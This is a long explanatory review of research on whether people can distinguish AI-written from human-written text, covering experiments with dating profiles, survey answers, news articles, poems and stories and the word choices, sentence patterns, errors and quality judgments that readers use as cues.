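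Judges called 65.7% of the selected AI profiles human, compared with 51.6% of the ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% of the real ones. For freelancers, they called 71% of the selected profiles human. One of those profiles described a mother of three and grandmother of two who had lived in Iowa all her life and loved to tell stories. It mentioned her family and her past, used many first-person pronouns, and contained small mistakes in English.

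Judges labeled 34.3% of the selected AI profiles and 48.3% of the real ones as AI-generated, which gives a d′ of about −0.36. The negative value means that the cues judges relied on misled them, and the AI profiles had been selected for this purpose.

These experiments show that predictions based on one group's verdicts also hold for new judges and new texts. They don't isolate the effect of any single cue, because the selected profiles differed from the others in many ways. A language model trained on verdicts was used alone to select the Airbnb profiles, so it isn't clear which features affected the judges' verdicts.

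### The same beliefs with other texts

People's beliefs about AI writing can also help them identify it, if the texts happen to match those beliefs. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, gave 42 students, most in computer science, 20 answers to an open question in an online survey. The question asked people to explain whether they would buy a car from a seller who offered a discount. Survey participants wrote ten of the answers, and ChatGPT wrote the other ten, which the researchers then ran through a humanizer called Undetectable.AI.

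The students were right 76% of the time. They recognised 73% of the AI answers and wrongly flagged 21% of the human ones, a d′ of about 1.4. After judging all 20, they described how they had decided:

| Criterion | Students who named it (of 42) |
|---|---|
| Text structure, including length and tone | 32 |
| Vocabulary | 32 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 22 |
| Past experience | 15 |
| How the writer justified the answer | 12 |
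| Personal information | 8 |
| Gut feeling | 6 |
| Emotions | 5 |

Many students associated technical, uncommon or formal words with AI and slang with people. This was an excellent cue for the 20 answers they judged. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where longer words and sentences lower the score, every human answer scored above 63 and every AI answer scored 61 or lower. Judges in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments also tended to associate long words with AI, but this misled them because the models had learned to write like site members and used shorter words than people did.

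Students who cited errors as a cue generally took them as a sign of a human author, reasoning that an AI wouldn't make mistakes. The writing checker Grammarly found no errors in ChatGPT's original answers, but the humanizer then added some. The final AI answers contained 13 errors in total and the human answers 10, so errors no longer pointed to a human author.

Lebrun and colleagues didn't test which of these criteria moved the students' verdicts. The students had the advantage of having already read every answer once, to rate its quality, and may also have known ChatGPT's style. With only ten texts of each kind, one unusual topic or setting could affect the results a lot. For instance, the humanizer was set to write at university level, which probably made the AI answers harder to read and easier to spot.

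In *A moral Turing test*, people judged whether short justifications of moral choices came from a human or an AI. They were more likely to call an answer human if it was short, contained typos or used the first person, and human answers did have these features more often. This doesn't by itself show that judges relied on them. Someone who recognised human answers in a different way would also label more of the answers with typos as human, because typos were more common in human answers.

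The researchers then had GPT-3.5 shorten the AI answers and add typos, which brought judges' accuracy below 60%. Typos were now equally common in human and AI answers, but judges still called answers with typos human more often. This is much stronger evidence that judges used typos as a cue, because typos no longer correlated with human authorship. Length stopped predicting verdicts once it no longer distinguished human from AI answers, so judges may never have relied on it much, although the rewriting also left less variation in length for them to react to.

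First-person pronouns remained a valid cue and were still associated with judges' verdicts. People use "I" more often than a language model does when they justify a moral choice, but everyone uses it in a dating profile.

### Whether a better strategy helps

Perhaps some people have better strategies than others, and an average over all judges hides them. Zaitsu and colleagues looked for this in their 2026 reanalysis. After judging the eight Japanese comments, each of the 390 participants had explained in a single answer what they paid attention to. A language model converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program grouped explanations with similar numbers. The researchers interpreted the four groups as strategies:

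| Stated strategy | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition, such as "just a feeling" | 61 | 0.41 |
| Style, such as phrasing and sentence endings | 65 | 0.43 |
| Syntax, such as conjunctions and how sentences connect | 48 | 0.44 |
| Overall patterns, such as structure, repetition and originality | 216 | 0.45 |

There are several reasons to doubt that more elaborate strategies work better, even though the order suggests they do and Zaitsu and colleagues had expected it.

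Because the analysis counted undecided (midpoint) answers as wrong, the chance level is about 0.43, not 0.50. This scoring also affects the comparison between groups, since people who explain their verdicts with "I don't know" may well choose the midpoint more often. If everyone's definite answers were right half the time, a group that chose the midpoint 8 percentage points more often would be 4 points less accurate, which is the whole difference between the top and bottom groups.

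The four groups are not distinct. Their silhouette score, which measures how much closer each explanation is to its own group than to the next nearest one, was 0.05. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. Two groups would have scored 0.15, but the researchers found four more informative. A different language model produced different groups. The four strategies are best seen as a summary of the explanations, not as four kinds of judge.

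Zaitsu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between individuals. Only one of the six comparisons between groups showed a clear difference, with the pattern group more accurate than the style group. But the model's results are hard to reconcile with the accuracies in the table. It estimates the pattern group's accuracy at about 51%, and this estimate is less precise than the one for the intuition group, even though the pattern group is more than three times as large. Mixed-up group labels would explain both oddities.

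Zaitsu and colleagues published the original data, from 403 participants, in 2025. Without the "neither" answers, 2,826 verdicts remain, of which 50.5% were correct. People called the AI comments AI 50.8% of the time and the human comment AI 51.5% of the time, so as a group they showed no ability to tell them apart. But there was only one human comment, so the result depends heavily on how typical it was.

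As with the online profiles, people still agreed to some extent about which texts seemed artificial. Again excluding "neither" answers, 65% thought the comment by Meta's Llama 3.1 was AI-written, but only 30% thought the same of the comment by OpenAI's o1. People were also more confident about the o1 comment than about the GPT-4o comment, even though more of them got it wrong. But there was only one comment from each model, so the differences may not reflect the models.

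When participants explained their judgments, they often mentioned phrasing (36 times), word usage (25), sentence endings (18), conjunctions (15) and punctuation (12). The features used by Zaitsu and colleagues' program also included conjunctions and punctuation marks, although they conclude that the program picks up deeper features while people rely on superficial impressions. The program also had exact counts and hundreds of labelled comments to compare them with. Someone who reads eight comments can feel that the conjunctions are odd without knowing how often people normally use them.

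People also described these strategies afterwards, each giving one description for eight separate verdicts. Those who are good at the task might just be better at describing what they do. To avoid this problem, Zaitsu and colleagues suggest randomly assigning people to concentrate on either syntax or surface style and seeing which group judges more accurately.

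## Word choice, sentence patterns and what experienced readers notice

Hardly anyone in the experiments with profiles and policy comments was known to be good at spotting AI text, so the reasons they gave mostly show how unskilled judges think. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) looked for people who were good at it and asked them what they noticed.

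### Five experiments with 300 articles

The articles were English non-fiction, mostly under 1,000 words. Half came from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and *Scientific American*. A language model wrote a counterpart to each of these articles, given its title, subtitle, rough length and publication name. Russell and colleagues hired judges through Upwork, a freelancing site, and gave them 60 articles per experiment, half of them AI-written, with the titles removed. The judges gave a verdict on each article, highlighted the passages they used as clues and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They judged 8 to 12 articles an hour, and nobody told them which verdicts were right.

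Nine people judged whether articles were written by GPT-4o or by humans. The four who didn't use language models for writing recognised 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1. One of these four used three AI systems every day, but in a finance job. The five who often used language models to write or edit recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3.

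Only these five experienced judges took part in the other four experiments, each with 60 new articles:

| Source of the AI articles | Recognised by Annotator 3 | Recognised by the other four (average) | Human articles wrongly flagged (average of all five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 94.2% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased sentence by sentence | 93.3% | 95.0% | 4.0% |
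| o1-pro | 16.7% | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the judges' cues | 0% | 92.5% | 7.3% |

The majority vote of the five judges was correct on 299 of the 300 articles, while the best single judge was right about 96% of the time. The majority was wrong only about an o1-pro article on a possible ninth planet. The three judges who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure hadn't found enough evidence in it to call it AI.

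The last experiment was the hardest for the judges. Russell and colleagues had paid each of them to list the clues they looked for, and combined the lists into a guide. They gave o1-pro the guide and told it to write articles that a reader with the same guide couldn't identify as AI-written. Four of the judges still identified 92.5% of the articles. Some of the listed clues were still there, and the judges also found new ones. For example, o1-pro now named real people instead of inventing them, but it called them "Dr." or "Prof." far more often than journalists do.

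### What the experienced judges noticed

| Cue | Share of explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Wheat that "stores" a lineage sounded like AI. Food described as "chunky" or "musky" sounded human. |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | An AI article kept using "it's not just this, it's this" and listing exactly three ideas. |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Faultless grammar suggested AI. A mixture of dashes, brackets and short bursts between commas suggested a human. |
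| Originality | 23.7% | A human wrote "catnip for a certain type of Reddit user". An AI had penguins "stand on their own flippers". |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every expert quoted in an AI article talked the same way, and much like the article itself. |
| Clarity | 19.5% | An AI article's sentences were precise and condensed, but it didn't flow. |

Formatting came up in 15.0% of the explanations, neat and optimistic conclusions in 13.1%, formality in 12.3%, and names and titles in 11.7%.

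These figures show how often the judges mentioned each cue, whether or not their verdict was right. GPT-4o sorted the 1,500 explanations into categories after the researchers checked its sorting against 25 they had sorted by hand. Unlike Jakesch and colleagues, Russell and colleagues didn't measure the features of the texts and compare them with the verdicts, so the table can't show how much each cue influenced the judges.

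They checked one cue against the articles, the name Emily or Sarah, which appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Only one of the five judges noticed this pattern, and commented on how many qualifications Dr. Emily Carter had accumulated. Others focused on lists of three, how the article flowed, or whether the quotations sounded natural.

The four inexperienced judges often looked at the same kinds of features as the experienced judges but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while the experienced judges knew particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led them to flag many human articles, since news reporters are supposed to sound neutral.

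### How two of the experienced judges went wrong

Annotator 3 never mentioned formality when explaining judgments in the experiments with Claude and with paraphrased articles. The articles by o1-pro used contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", and Annotator 3 took this informal style as a sign of a human author. In the first o1-pro experiment, the annotator mentioned formality in 66.7% of explanations and recognised only 5 of the 30 o1-pro articles. In the last experiment, where o1-pro wrote with the guide, the annotator mentioned formality in 83.3% of explanations and recognised none of the 30.

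It isn't clear whether Annotator 3 had also become more reluctant to answer "AI" in general. That reluctance would normally lower the false positive rate, but Annotator 3 had wrongly flagged none of the human articles in the previous two experiments, so the rate could not fall any further.

Annotator 2 relied more than the others on known AI words and had only ever used ChatGPT. When the AI articles came from Claude, this judge's true positive rate fell from 96.7% to 80%, and the false positive rate rose from 0 to 30%. Scientific American describes different models as having different idiolects, linguists' term for one person's habits of speech. A judge who has learned the words typical of one model may therefore fail to recognise text from another. But three of the other judges hadn't used Claude either, and they recognised at least 96.7% of its articles, presumably because they also used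 cues other than vocabulary.

Vocabulary also caused some of the group's false alarms. When judges wrongly flagged a human article, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the journalist had written "delve" or "crucial".

### How far the result can be trusted

The experienced judges' scores on the GPT-4o articles are somewhat inflated, because four of the five had to do well on those articles to be included. The fifth came from a pilot study, scoring almost perfectly while the four inexperienced judges scored near chance. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people with a similar background, all of whom often used language models and had edited the models' output. Each began with five articles that at most two of the five people in the pilot had judged correctly. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to judge the rest of the 60 articles.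 Four of them reached the score of 54 required for inclusion.

So six of the ten frequent users didn't qualify, which the paper's title rather obscures. They weren't necessarily bad at the task, because someone who judges 80% of such difficult articles correctly would fail the five-article trial about one time in four.

The four later experiments are a fairer test, since nobody had to pass them to be included in the study. In them, the five judges recognised 85.5% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human ones. They were right 89.7% of the time overall, and individual scores ranged from 76% to 97%. Each judge gave 240 verdicts, so even the lowest score is too high to be luck.

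The skill is real, but five people can't show how common it is or where it comes from. Editing AI text may teach people to recognise it, or observant editors may be better at spotting it to begin with and more likely to get this kind of work. Working with words doesn't seem to be enough, because the inexperienced group included a writer and a copywriter. Biyang Guo and colleagues found that frequent users did far better than others, which fits either explanation.

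Which cues are useful also depends on the kind of text. Russell and colleagues prompted the models to include quotations from relevant experts. The models had no interviews to draw on, so they had to make the quotations up. Stilted quotations and recurring names were therefore good cues for these articles, but they wouldn't help with a school essay that quotes nobody.

The pilot provides a little evidence from fiction. Its one experienced judge also read human stories from a Reddit writing forum and AI-generated stories, and recognised 96.7% of the AI ones. The published table gives this judge a false positive rate of 93.3%, which would mean the judge called almost every story AI. That is hard to believe, because Russell and colleagues write that even the inexperienced judges did better on stories than on articles. The column probably shows the share of human stories judged correctly. Either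 way, the stories were easier to tell apart than two polished texts would be, because the Reddit writers used slang, abbreviations and capitals that nobody had asked the model to imitate.

### Whether models really overuse these words

Counts from large collections of text help to show which of the experienced judges' cues are valid.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used about 8,300 human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the result with the human's next 500 words.

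GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. If GPT-4o normally used it once per passage, only about one human passage in 700 would have contained it. Seeing the word in a text like these is strong evidence that GPT-4o wrote it. But a reader who relied on "tapestry" alone would miss the 77% of GPT-4o's passages that didn't contain it. Recognising nearly all AI texts takes a long list of such words, or other cues.

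Jakesch and colleagues found that rare words were a sign of a human author in online profiles, although the results above may seem to support the inexperienced judges' suspicion of fancy words. Both findings can be true if models overuse a few dozen uncommon words and use most other uncommon words less than people do. Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing", a volunteer-written guide to finding undisclosed AI text in the encyclopedia, warns that a word's synonyms aren't suspicious just because the word is. Genre also matters. Reinhart and colleagues point out that "palpable" stands out in a newspaper report but would go unnoticed in a novel.

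Researchers choose the prompts in an experiment like this, and the public may use models differently. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided this problem by analyzing 15.1 million abstracts of published biomedical papers. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. The actual frequency was 28.0 times the predicted one for "delves", 13.8 times for "underscores" and 10.7 times for "showcasing".

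The ratio can also be used to estimate roughly how likely it is that a single abstract containing the word involved a chatbot. If a word appears r times as often as predicted, then 1 − 1/r of the abstracts containing it wouldn't have done so under the old trend. For "delves", that is 96%. Attributing this excess to chatbot use assumes that authors weren't picking up the word from chatbots and using it themselves, which Kobak and colleagues think happens much more slowly. The ratio also can't be used to tell whether a model wrote the abstract or just polished it.

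Common words are much weaker evidence of AI use. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, but many authors used that word before chatbots existed. Kobak and colleagues combined many words to estimate how widespread AI use was, and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

New research topics can't easily explain the change. During the pandemic, nearly all the words that surged were related to the subject, such as "respiratory". In 2024, nearly all were style words, and two-thirds of those 379 words were verbs.

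### Whether AI text has a smaller vocabulary

The experienced judges described AI wording as repetitive, and some measurements support this. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a larger vocabulary and vary their phrases more than AI does. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its larger AI collection and 870 times in the human one.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared peer reviews by people and by 12 language models, dividing the number of different words in each review by its total number of words. This ratio averaged 0.73 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models. The models' reviews were longer, which lowers the ratio because common words like "the" repeat. But length can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest ratio even though its reviews were the shortest of any model's, at 194 words against 155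 for people.

*Human vs. LLM Creativity* found the opposite in a creative writing task. On a measure designed to be less affected by length, the largest group of AI texts scored 191 for variety of vocabulary, compared with 97 for similar human texts. The results may be compatible, because a model can use many different words within one story and reuse them in the next. Someone who edits AI text every week might notice that repetition, which can't be seen in a single text.

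### Sentence patterns

Reinhart and colleagues also counted 66 features of grammar and style. The largest differences were in constructions that few readers could name:

- GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. Its sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows" has two of them.
- It used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often.
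- It joined words or phrases with "and" 1.9 times as often.
- It used passive sentences that don't mention who did the action about half as often.

The difference in participial clauses between each GPT-4o passage and its human counterpart averaged 1.38 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, GPT-4o's passage had more of these clauses in about nine out of ten pairs. A judge who only counted these clauses could be more accurate than most participants in experiments on detecting AI text.

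A program using all 66 features told one model's passages from human ones with 93–98% accuracy in most comparisons, even when trained on a different collection of texts. It did much worse on scientific abstracts by the older GPT-3.5, so some of what it had learned applied only to certain models or genres. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, also found systematic grammatical differences between real *New York Times* articles and imitations by six models.

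The patterns that Russell and colleagues' judges named, such as "not only … but also" and lists of three, are harder to check. The closest feature that Reinhart and colleagues counted is phrases joined with "and", which doesn't distinguish two items from three. Wikipedia's editors, who have long experience with suspicious edits, list both patterns in their guide to signs of AI writing. But they cite Russell and colleagues for both, so the guide is only partly independent evidence, and they don't report how often human editors write this way.

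The guide has better evidence for a less noticeable pattern, which is that models tend to avoid "is" and "are". For example, they write that a gallery "serves as" an exhibition space instead of saying that it is one. The editors cite a study that found that the use of "is" and "are" in academic writing fell by more than 10% in 2023, after years of little change. Both words also became less common when the same researchers had GPT-3.5 revise sentences from 10,000 abstracts.

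Some grammatical cues point in opposite directions in different studies. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. But in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, which used older models that anyone can download, people used more nouns and adjectives and the models used more pronouns. The studies used different types of text and different models, and either could explain the conflicting results.

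### Why chatbots have a style of their own

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which turns it into something like ChatGPT. Reinhart and colleagues compared both versions of Meta's Llama 3. The base models used most features about as often as people did. The further training pushed the models towards nouns, participles and words like "palpable". Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

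Clark and colleagues generated their stories with a base version of GPT-3, which would have had little of the chatbot style that Russell and colleagues' judges had learned to recognise. Those judges might have struggled to identify these stories, or Jakesch and colleagues' profiles, as AI text.

The further training also helps explain why asking for a different style has a limited effect. Reinhart and colleagues gave their models 500 words of the human author's writing to imitate, but the output still drifted from that style. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that prompting reduced some of the differences only marginally. Wang and colleagues' more detailed prompts helped more, but didn't hide the AI text completely.

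### Punctuation and layout

The em dash is probably the most famous supposed sign of AI writing, but the evidence for it here is thin. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* notes that Reinhart's team didn't look at punctuation or formatting. Russell and colleagues' judges associated dashes with human writers, because the AI articles they read tended to avoid them. Wikipedia's editors have listed em dashes as a sign of AI, but the version quoted in FlowingData's *signs of ai writing on wikipedia* (2025) stressed that people use them too. The editors now associate the newest models with shorter sentences and more full stops and commas, so the reliability of em dashes as a cue could depend on which model wrote the text.

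Layout can reveal much more if the text still has its original formatting. Chatbots often format their answers in Markdown, a system that marks bold type with pairs of asterisks and headings with hash signs. Wikipedia uses a different system, so stray Markdown there suggests that someone pasted in a chatbot's answer. The guide's editors named it among the most common signs of new AI text in October 2026. On a website where everyone writes in Markdown, asterisks would not suggest AI use. The editors caution that some of their signs, especially those involving punctuation and formatting, may not apply outside Wikipedia.

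The most common signs on their list also included unnecessary comments about media coverage and vague statements that a person is "associated with" something. For example, a model might write that someone is "associated with leadership" of a company, where a human editor would write that they ran it. Wang and colleagues' annotators similarly wrote that models give fewer details than people do.

### What remains in the models of 2026

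Most of the numbers above come from GPT-4o and models of a similar age. The words that models overuse have changed since then, and "delve" has largely disappeared. But newer models still leave enough traces for good automated detectors, at least, to identify their text.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each write 1,000 short texts to match 1,000 human ones. The models had to write plain prose without headings, lists or Markdown, so that layout wouldn't identify their texts. The same 15 models then acted as judges. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 99.2% of the time on average and did worst on its own texts, at 94.2%. Averaged over all the judges, accuracy was highest for texts by Llama 3.3 (80%) and lowest for those by Claude Opus 4.7 (72.8%).

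The models' explanations often cited structured, generic writing as a sign of AI. When the models mistook an AI text for a human one, the explanations often cited its specific details. People give the same reasons, though a model's explanation may be no more reliable than a person's as a guide to what led to the verdict. The accuracy figures call for caution, partly because the human texts came from a public dataset. The newer models may have seen some of them during training, which would make those texts easier to recognise as human.

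Human writing that a model has edited can be far harder to recognise. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared original scientific texts with versions that language models had modified. The modified texts had more negations and adverbial clauses and fewer dates. But given a random pair of one original and one modified text, a statistical model using such features would pick out the modified one only 65% of the time. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.54, hardly better than ordinary readers in *TURING* did with texts written entirely by AI.

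AI editing seems to change essays more than scientific prose, possibly because scientific prose is already formal and impersonal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that even models asked for minimal edits increased the number of adjectives in essays by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%.

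## Mistakes, nonsense and perceived quality

A spelling mistake can suggest either a poor program or a hurried person. The judges in Jakesch and colleagues' study interpreted mistakes both ways, and as a group they slightly favored the wrong interpretation.

Whether a mistake suggests a human or an AI author depends on how often each makes it. Suppose half of a set of dating profiles are AI-written, and 40% of the human profiles contain a spelling mistake, compared with 10% of the AI ones. A profile with a mistake then has a 20% chance of being AI-written. Now suppose the texts are newspaper articles, again half of them AI-written, and copy editors let a mistake through in only 2% of the human ones. If the AI rate is still 10%, an article with a mistake has an 83% chance of being AI-written.

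Spelling and grammar mistakes are surface errors, which a reader can often spot within one sentence. Errors of meaning include contradictions, irrelevant passages, violations of common sense and factual errors. A reader has to remember what came earlier or know something about the subject to notice them.

### Why early models wrote nonsense

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate rule then picks one. (Strictly, it picks tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, compared three such rules using GPT-2:

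- Unrestricted sampling draws from all the words in proportion to their probability. Each unlikely word rarely comes up, but there are so many of them that one regularly does, and it can derail the text.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the k likeliest words, here 40.
- Nucleus sampling draws from the likeliest words that together hold a set share of the probability, here 96%. That may be a handful of words when the next one is obvious and thousands when it isn't.

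University students judged passages of up to 192 tokens after going through ten examples together. A program based on the language model BERT judged passages of the same length:

| Rule for picking words | Students' accuracy | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 71% | 79% |
| Top-k | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus | 77% | 81% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for the program. Limiting GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each step prevented many of the blunders that people notice, but it also made the model use common words slightly too often. People don't notice this excess, but a program can measure it. When GPT-2 started a text without a prompt under this rule, about 80% of its first words came from the 500 most common ones. In human writing and text from the other two rules, the same share was spread over at least 1,100 words.

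Ippolito and colleagues describe a general trade-off: as more unlikely words become available, people get better at detecting AI text and software gets worse. The students' results fit this only partly, because they did better with nucleus sampling than with unrestricted sampling. They made roughly 80 judgments of AI passages for each sampling rule, so the difference between 71% and 77% could easily be luck, though the drop to 64% is less likely to be.

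The human passages that students mistook for machine text often had formatting faults that arose when the researchers extracted the text from web pages.

### Which errors the texts contained

To find out which errors are valid cues, researchers need readers to mark errors without guessing who wrote the text. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) trained and tested crowd workers, then paid them to mark every problem in a set of paragraphs as one of ten types. Each paragraph continued the opening sentence of a news article, and ten workers read it without knowing whether a journalist or a language model had written it.

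| Problem | How it changed with larger models, and how journalists compared |
|---|---|
| False facts, breaches of common sense, incoherence | Fell with model size, and journalists had the fewest |
| Straying from the opening sentence, faulty grammar | Stopped falling at GPT-3, and journalists had fewer |
| Wrong arithmetic | Stopped falling at GPT-3, at about the journalists' level |
| Self-contradiction, repetition | Rose in some larger models, and journalists had fewer |
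| Claims a reader would have to look up, technical jargon | Journalists had the most |

Faulty grammar was a sign of a machine in these articles but of a person in Jakesch and colleagues' dating profiles, probably because newspapers employ editors and people who write dating profiles usually don't.

The smallest model, GPT-2 Small, produced surprisingly few self-contradictions. Dou and colleagues suggest this was because its text was too incoherent to contain claims that could contradict each other.

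The type of problem distinguishes AI text from human text better than the number does. The published totals work out to an average of 4.6 problems marked per worker in each paragraph by GPT-2 Small, 3.8 for the larger GPT-2 XL, 3.0 for GPT-3 and 2.9 for journalists. These counts include jargon and claims the reader would need to look up, which aren't errors. A judge who relied only on a sense that something was wrong would have had little chance of telling GPT-3 from a journalist.

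The rule for picking words also made a large difference to the number of errors. When GPT-3 always picked the most likely word, its text had more errors than GPT-2 XL's. Readers found as few errors in its text as in the journalists' when this rule was combined with a penalty for words it had already used.

A valid cue helps only if the judge notices it. On average, one worker marked 31% of the words that any of the other nine had marked as off-topic, 9% of those marked as self-contradictory and 2% of those marked as breaking common sense. Some of those marks were probably mistaken, which would make the workers look less observant than they were. But Dou and colleagues judged that most of the marks identified real problems, and the workers had been trained to look for them.

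### Which errors helped judges

In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) let players of their sentence-by-sentence game say why they thought a text was machine-written before learning whether they were right. The players were students in a university AI course, and the final data covered 21,646 rounds, most using text from GPT-2 XL.

Participants correctly identified the first sentence written by the model 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. An exact answer scored five points. Participants averaged 2.08 points per round, while random guessing would have averaged 1.31.

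Players scored higher on average when they cited errors of meaning than when they cited surface errors. Rounds in which they cited a breach of common sense, irrelevance or a contradiction averaged between 2.53 and 2.57 points. Rounds in which they cited grammar averaged 1.78, the lowest of any reason, and "generic" text was also among the lower-scoring reasons.

Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which penalized stopping early more than stopping slightly late. A grammar mistake can appear in any sentence, while a contradiction or a change of subject may take several sentences to become obvious. Players who cited errors of meaning may therefore have scored better partly because they stopped later.

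Players spotted generated text more easily in recipes than in stories or news. A recipe opens with a list of ingredients, so a player can check whether the steps use anything that isn't listed. GPT-2 also got the order of steps wrong, and a cook would notice an instruction to whisk eggs before cracking them. Common-sense errors made up 26% of the reasons players gave for recipes and 10% for news and stories.

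But people overlooked even glaring errors in meaning. In 214 rounds, the passage switched to an unrelated news article instead of a model's text. Players averaged 2.75 points in these rounds, higher than for any model's text but far below the maximum of five.

Dugan and colleagues also found that players did best on text generated with unrestricted sampling, which supports Ippolito and colleagues' account of where noticeable errors come from. In a later round of the game, players' performance didn't differ significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-2 XL. Dugan and colleagues attribute this mainly to showing one sentence at a time, which gave players less context. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-3's mistakes were as noticeable as GPT-2 XL's.

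### What has changed since

These experiments used models that are now outdated. Chein and colleagues note that people could generally recognise the output of early systems, but studies of newer ones often find that people perform at chance.

Grammar mistakes used to suggest AI, but now they suggest a human writer. Russell and colleagues' experienced judges took faultless grammar as a clue to AI. In *A moral Turing test*, typos were a valid sign of a human until the researchers had a model add some. Chatbots don't usually make typos, but anyone can fake this cue by asking for them.

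Errors of meaning are harder for a model to correct, because it has to detect them first. However, the recent evidence that these errors help people identify AI text is fairly thin, and most of it concerns knowledge that only some readers have. Wang and colleagues' annotators noticed when a model missed a regional or religious nuance, but they were native speakers reading about their own cultures. A foreign reader might have found the same passage convincing.

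False facts pose the same problem. Russell and colleagues' judges couldn't easily know that a model had invented an expert, so they recognized invented experts by the style of their quotations. A false date or percentage has no style to notice, so it helps only judges who know the correct one.

Readers would also be wrong to suspect every claim they can't verify. When Dou and colleagues' readers marked claims they would have had to look up, they marked more in journalists' paragraphs than in any model's. Journalists write about particular people and events that most readers have never heard of.

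### Crediting a person with the better text

The assumption that a well-written text comes from a person misleads judges once they like the AI texts more than the human ones. It follows from treating nonsense as a sign of a machine, and it was sensible while models wrote badly.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people to tell poems by well-known poets from ChatGPT imitations in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. Participants were right 46.6% of the time. Assuming no bias toward either answer, that is a d′ of about −0.17, so they must have taken some signs of AI writing as signs of human writing, or the reverse.

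In a second experiment, 696 other people rated the poems. Dataconomy reports that one group was told the poems were by people, another was told they were by AI, and a third was told nothing. Participants rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, but those who believed a poem came from AI rated it lower.

Porter and Machery think that people enjoyed the AI poems more, and assumed a person had written them, because they were easier to understand. ChatGPT's imitations have an explicit mood and theme. A poem by T. S. Eliot is harder to follow, and readers may mistake its difficulty for a machine's incoherence.

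A slight preference is enough to produce such a result. If readers preferred the AI poem in 55% of pairs and always guessed that a person had written the one they preferred, they would be right 45% of the time.

But the data don't fully support this explanation. Different people guessed who wrote the poems and rated them, so the experiments can't show that someone who liked a poem was more likely to call it human. The labels show that a belief about the author changes how much people like a poem, but not that liking a poem changes the belief. Both effects would occur if people expect AI to write badly, but people might also give a poem they enjoyed a lower rating because they disapprove of how it was made.

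Earlier studies of poetry suggest that how much readers liked a poem used to be a better cue to whether AI wrote it. Porter and Machery cite work by Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink in which readers rated AI poems below human ones. Readers could tell the two apart when the researchers picked the AI poems at random, but not when a person had picked the best of them. Selection removed the bad poems, and presumably much of what readers had used to recognize AI writing.

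### Short stories

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg's *Bot or not* (2026), in *Judgment and Decision Making*, tested the same idea with fiction. The Beijing newspaper 新京报, in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), reports that the study used three stories written by humans and three that AI had generated from them. Each of 1,682 people read one story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. Sears and Weisberg told some readers correctly whether a human or AI had written the story, and told others the opposite.

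Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also gave higher ratings to stories they thought a person had written, whether or not that was true. As a result, AI stories labelled as human-written were rated highest, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

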